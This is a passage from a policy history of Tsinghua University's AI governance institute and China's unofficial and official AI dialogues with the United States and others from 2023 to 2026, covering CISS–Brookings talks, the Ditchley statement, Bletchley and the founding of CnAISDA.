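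At the same forum, Zhu Xufeng, dean of the School of Public Policy and Management, presented the newly launched Agent Safety Governance Framework. It offers a way to identify the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), assess their capabilities and classify threats, so it is closer in subject to the 2023 draft than anything else released that day. The institute hosted the launch but did not name the framework's authors in its account of the event.

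Xue's most direct involvement with frontier risk in 2026 has been outside I-AIIG. In March, as an adviser to a committee of the World Internet Conference (2026), he joined a meeting to plan a report on the risks and governance of frontier AI. He is on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell; its contributors express their views as individuals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists him as a speaker at its summer forum on frontier and agentic AI, whose subjects included self-improving AI. He also discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it in an interview with the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* that Pekingnology (2026) translated.

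Another of the institute's leaders, Xiao Qian, has since written about the subject for readers abroad. Xiao, one of the two vice deans who had reviewed the Alibaba draft, is also deputy director of CISS. In an article in *Foreign Policy* shortly before September 2026, Xiao argued that accidents involving frontier systems were becoming more common and that their risks crossed borders. The article's main recommendation was that China and the United States keep talking about AI even as they compete.

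## Talks with American and other foreign experts in 2023

In 2023, when the Chinese and American governments had no formal talks on AI, Xiao Qian was already meeting American experts on behalf of CISS. This was a Track 2 dialogue, in which unofficial experts from different countries discuss a policy question but cannot commit their governments. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials also attend. CISS held the best-documented closed talks with Americans, while I-AIIG mostly dealt with foreigners more openly, through its yearly forum and visits to Tsinghua.

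### What unofficial talks can do

A professor or a retired general can suggest a limit on military AI, hear the objections and drop it without embarrassing anyone, whereas an official who suggests one appears to be making an offer. Unofficial talks can also prepare for official ones. CISS and Brookings, an American think tank, have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two organizations worked discreetly partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

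*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that participants in talks about the most advanced systems may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal capabilities by accident. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) nevertheless describes such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, and advises organisers on avoiding harm.

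Few meetings in 2023 dealt with those systems. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Two were mainly about frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts. Fewer were scientists or people from AI companies, and few were specialists in fields such as biosecurity, where misuse of AI could do great harm.

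### The CISS dialogue with Brookings

The dialogue with Brookings was mainly about military AI. Fu Ying and the American general John Allen chaired its sixth round, held online on 7 April 2022. CISS (2022) reported that more than 30 people compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons, worked through hypothetical cases and discussed how to test AI systems before using them. They concluded that the two countries would have to agree on rules for using autonomous weapons before they could discuss confidence-building measures.

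The eighth round took place in Milan on 29 September 2023, with the Minderoo Foundation as a third host. Xiao moderated a session on terminology, and Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic moderated one on military scenarios, which included drone swarms and large language models. According to CISS (2023), the two sides agreed to keep working on terminology, write common scenarios and publish their joint research in due course.

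The glossary shows how slow this work is. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report by CISS, says that the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that they had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. The teams discussed the first six in February 2024, more than four years after the dialogue began. All six concerned weapons, autonomy or the way people work with machines. According to the Brookings Institution, the teams set each government's published definitions of these six side by side and did not try to write shared ones.

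The two teams made more progress on principles. Both accepted that weapons using AI should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither Xue Lan nor Liang Zheng is on the team list in the interim report, though a few members chose not to be named. The list gives Xiao's post at CISS but not the one at I-AIIG. Other sources use either title or both, and CISS (2024) used both for a round of talks with Europeans that May. So one of I-AIIG's vice deans was in Milan, but on behalf of CISS. The institute had also helped the project by having the two teams present their first findings at its inaugural forum in December 2020.

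On 24 October 2023 CISS also met a European partner, the mediation organisation Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, to discuss military AI and how China and the European Union each approach AI security. CISS (2023) lists Xiao among the participants, again as deputy director of CISS. The participants agreed to strengthen communication, and the two organisations held a second round of China–EU talks in May 2024.

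### Other meetings between Chinese and Americans

It is unclear whether I-AIIG took part in two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024), a weaker source, names the convenor as the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation. None of these accounts names the part of Tsinghua involved, which could have been I-AIIG, CISS or one of the university's computer science institutes.

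Other Chinese universities and organisations also held talks with Americans. Renmin University of China held two rounds with Yale in April 2023 on AI, industry, social governance and U.S.-China relations (Renmin University of China, 2023). On 9 and 10 December, former officials, academics and businesspeople from both countries met in Suzhou to discuss the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024) lists 13 Chinese delegates, none from Tsinghua. The two delegations recommended a Track 1.5 process on AI and a bilingual glossary of AI terms, which CISS and Brookings were already compiling.

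Xue later joined a US–China dialogue himself. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists him in the Chinese delegation on 28 February 2025, with his titles at Schwarzman College and I-AIIG. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs led that delegation. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and former treasury secretary Larry Summers led the Americans. The two sides discussed the risks in AI governance and said they were willing to continue talking.

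### The September seminar and the institute's visitors

On 10 September 2023, I-AIIG and CISS held a seminar on global AI governance. All the invitees came from Chinese institutions, which included universities, foreign policy institutes, a military university and two technology companies. They discussed how China should take part in global governance and where it would compete or cooperate with the United States. They also discussed how to build an international mechanism and write rules that many countries could accept. The difficulties they saw included countries' differing needs and a shortage of knowledge about governing AI.

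CISS's *The 75th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023) names 14 participants, including Xue, Liang and Xiao. At least seven of the 14 are also on the team list for the Brookings dialogue, and the seminar took place 19 days before the Milan round. It may therefore have given Xue and Liang a chance to influence what the Chinese team took to Milan, although CISS does not describe it as a preparatory meeting.

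One of those seven, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), led the writing of SIIS's *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published the following month. It includes a chapter on how China could take part in making international AI rules. CISS and a Peking University institute were partners in the report, but I-AIIG was not.

I-AIIG's own foreign contacts that year were mostly visits, which its leaders often used to recruit speakers. Stuart Russell, already an "academic member" of the institute, visited on 9 June to discuss generative AI. According to I-AIIG (2023), he said that people who build AI still had too little experience of making policy, and that regulators first had to be clear about their ultimate goal. Xiao, as the institute's vice dean, invited him to the December forum. A group from the Royal Society, Britain's academy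 of sciences, discussed AI and data policy on 5 November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk visited on 16 November, and Liang proposed closer cooperation with the centre at the forum. I-AIIG notes that people from Concordia AI also attended.

### Ditchley Park, the Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In a joint statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the four and 15 others wrote that AI may threaten human existence "in the coming decades". They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits. They also wanted "red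 lines" that would require operators to shut down every copy of a system immediately if it crossed one. They asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, a request also made in the consensus paper that Xue co-wrote the same month.

Three of the four conveners had an academic tie to I-AIIG, but none signed as its representative. Xue did not sign the first statement. Singer and colleagues report that he signed two of the dialogue's first three statements, so he must have signed the second and third.

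Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* pointed out that China already had registration and security reviews for algorithms, though not for frontier risks. China could therefore have adopted part of the Ditchley proposal by extending existing tools. The proposal also demanded that developers prove, during training, that a model would not cross a red line, and China's rules had no equivalent.

On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a government statement of principles. Nothing public shows that anyone from I-AIIG helped to write it. China called for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on levels of risk, and for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists. But much of the text was about respect for sovereignty, every country's equal right to develop AI, and more influence for developing countries. China also supported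 discussions within the United Nations on an international institution for AI. This agenda is broader than that of the Ditchley scientists and less likely to slow China's developers.

Two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening about human control and the representation of developing countries. Concordia AI also lists attendees from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI itself, but none from I-AIIG. Xue may have advised Wu's ministry beforehand through the national expert committee, but there is no evidence that he did.

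### The Hong Kong forum

The institute was much more visible on 8 and 9 December, when Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) held that year's International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The forum met in Hong Kong for the first time, and its theme was "Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance". About 400 people attended the first day, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua and HKUST Jointly Organize International AI Forum* (2023). Xue chaired the forum's academic committee, Liang joined the main roundtable and Xiao chaired the second morning's keynote talks.

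Few Chinese meetings on AI governance could attract so many Western companies, though not all of their speakers came in person. HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) shows that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent a ten-minute recording. Bengio and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, were to speak by video link. Sellitto of Anthropic was also on the programme, ten weeks after moderating in Milan.

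The session on frontier safety took place on the second afternoon, at the same time as one on sustainable development, and ended with the release of the draft on best practices. Ba argued that researchers need foresight about how models may progress and insight into how they work, as well as oversight. Sellitto explained Anthropic's policy of tightening its safety and security measures as its models become more capable. Gao Qiqi, one of Xue's co-authors on the consensus paper, thought that technical work on making models follow human values could not replace governance, including third-party audits.

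According to Concordia AI's summary, all the participants thought testing models for dangerous capabilities was important but found current tests limited. They also agreed that frontier risks deserved attention even if they were speculative, and that countries needed a common way to sort risks and plan responses. They differed more on how to achieve this. Some speakers warned against modelling AI governance too closely on existing institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that developers should openly release the most advanced models, but did not think keeping them closed would guarantee safety. Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua predicted that aligning models with human values would eventually take more computing power than training them, and wanted more money spent on alignment.

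Angela Zhang, a law professor in Hong Kong, said that tension between countries was leading them to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, wanted governments to talk less about competition and export controls and more about common interests. That position is easier for a Chinese expert to take than for an American official, since the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

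The forum went abroad the next year, to the National University of Singapore.

### The government talks

Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on 15 November 2023, before the Hong Kong forum, to begin official talks on AI. Their advisers had different ideas about the agenda. In an article published in translation by CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Tsinghua researchers expected more from subjects such as AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism than from military ones. The Brookings Institution wanted the governments to discuss military AI directly, along with attacks on infrastructure and the release of pathogens.

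The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies, including the CAC and the science ministry. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans objected to China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

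Later that year the two countries agreed that people must keep control over nuclear weapons, which the CISS and Brookings teams had already accepted. This is the closest match between what the experts agreed and what the governments did. The experts may have influenced the governments, but two nuclear powers could easily have reached that position without help. Any credit would belong more to CISS than to I-AIIG.

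Official talks then stopped for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the two presidents' agreement in May 2026 to restart them, and Quartz (2026) reported plans for a meeting that September. The unofficial dialogue continued in the meantime. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, a 2026 interview, a member of the American team discusses a recent appearance on stage with Xiao.

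### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States had announced government institutes to study the safety of advanced AI. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at an event that I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted alongside the AI summit in Paris. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and Singer and colleagues name Xue, Yao and Fu among the people who built it.

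The three Carnegie authors regard CnAISDA as a case of safety ideas spreading from one political system to another through contacts between experts. The sequence of events supports this view. After Bletchley, some of China's leading AI experts wanted an institute of their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to Max Tegmark, who had signed the Ditchley statement and spoken at I-AIIG's first forum in 2020. Oliver Guest, one of the authors, had recommended such dialogues in 2023, so he had a reason to look for signs that they work. But the account also draws on dozens of interviews, and the model of a national safety institute clearly came from abroad.

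Singer and colleagues themselves trace Chinese technical experts' worry about losing control of AI to the late 2010s, so it did not have to come from abroad. Foreign contacts probably mattered more for giving these experts an example to copy and the government a reason to listen to them.

The government's reason for backing CnAISDA may have had little to do with safety. Singer and colleagues caution that the state probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global talks, and CnAISDA's design supports this view. When they wrote in June 2025, its main function was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Nor had it led to a domestic requirement for rigorous safety tests of Chinese frontier models. The experts' contacts explain who built the association and what they intended, but the government's wish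 to take part in global talks better explains why it allowed them to build it.
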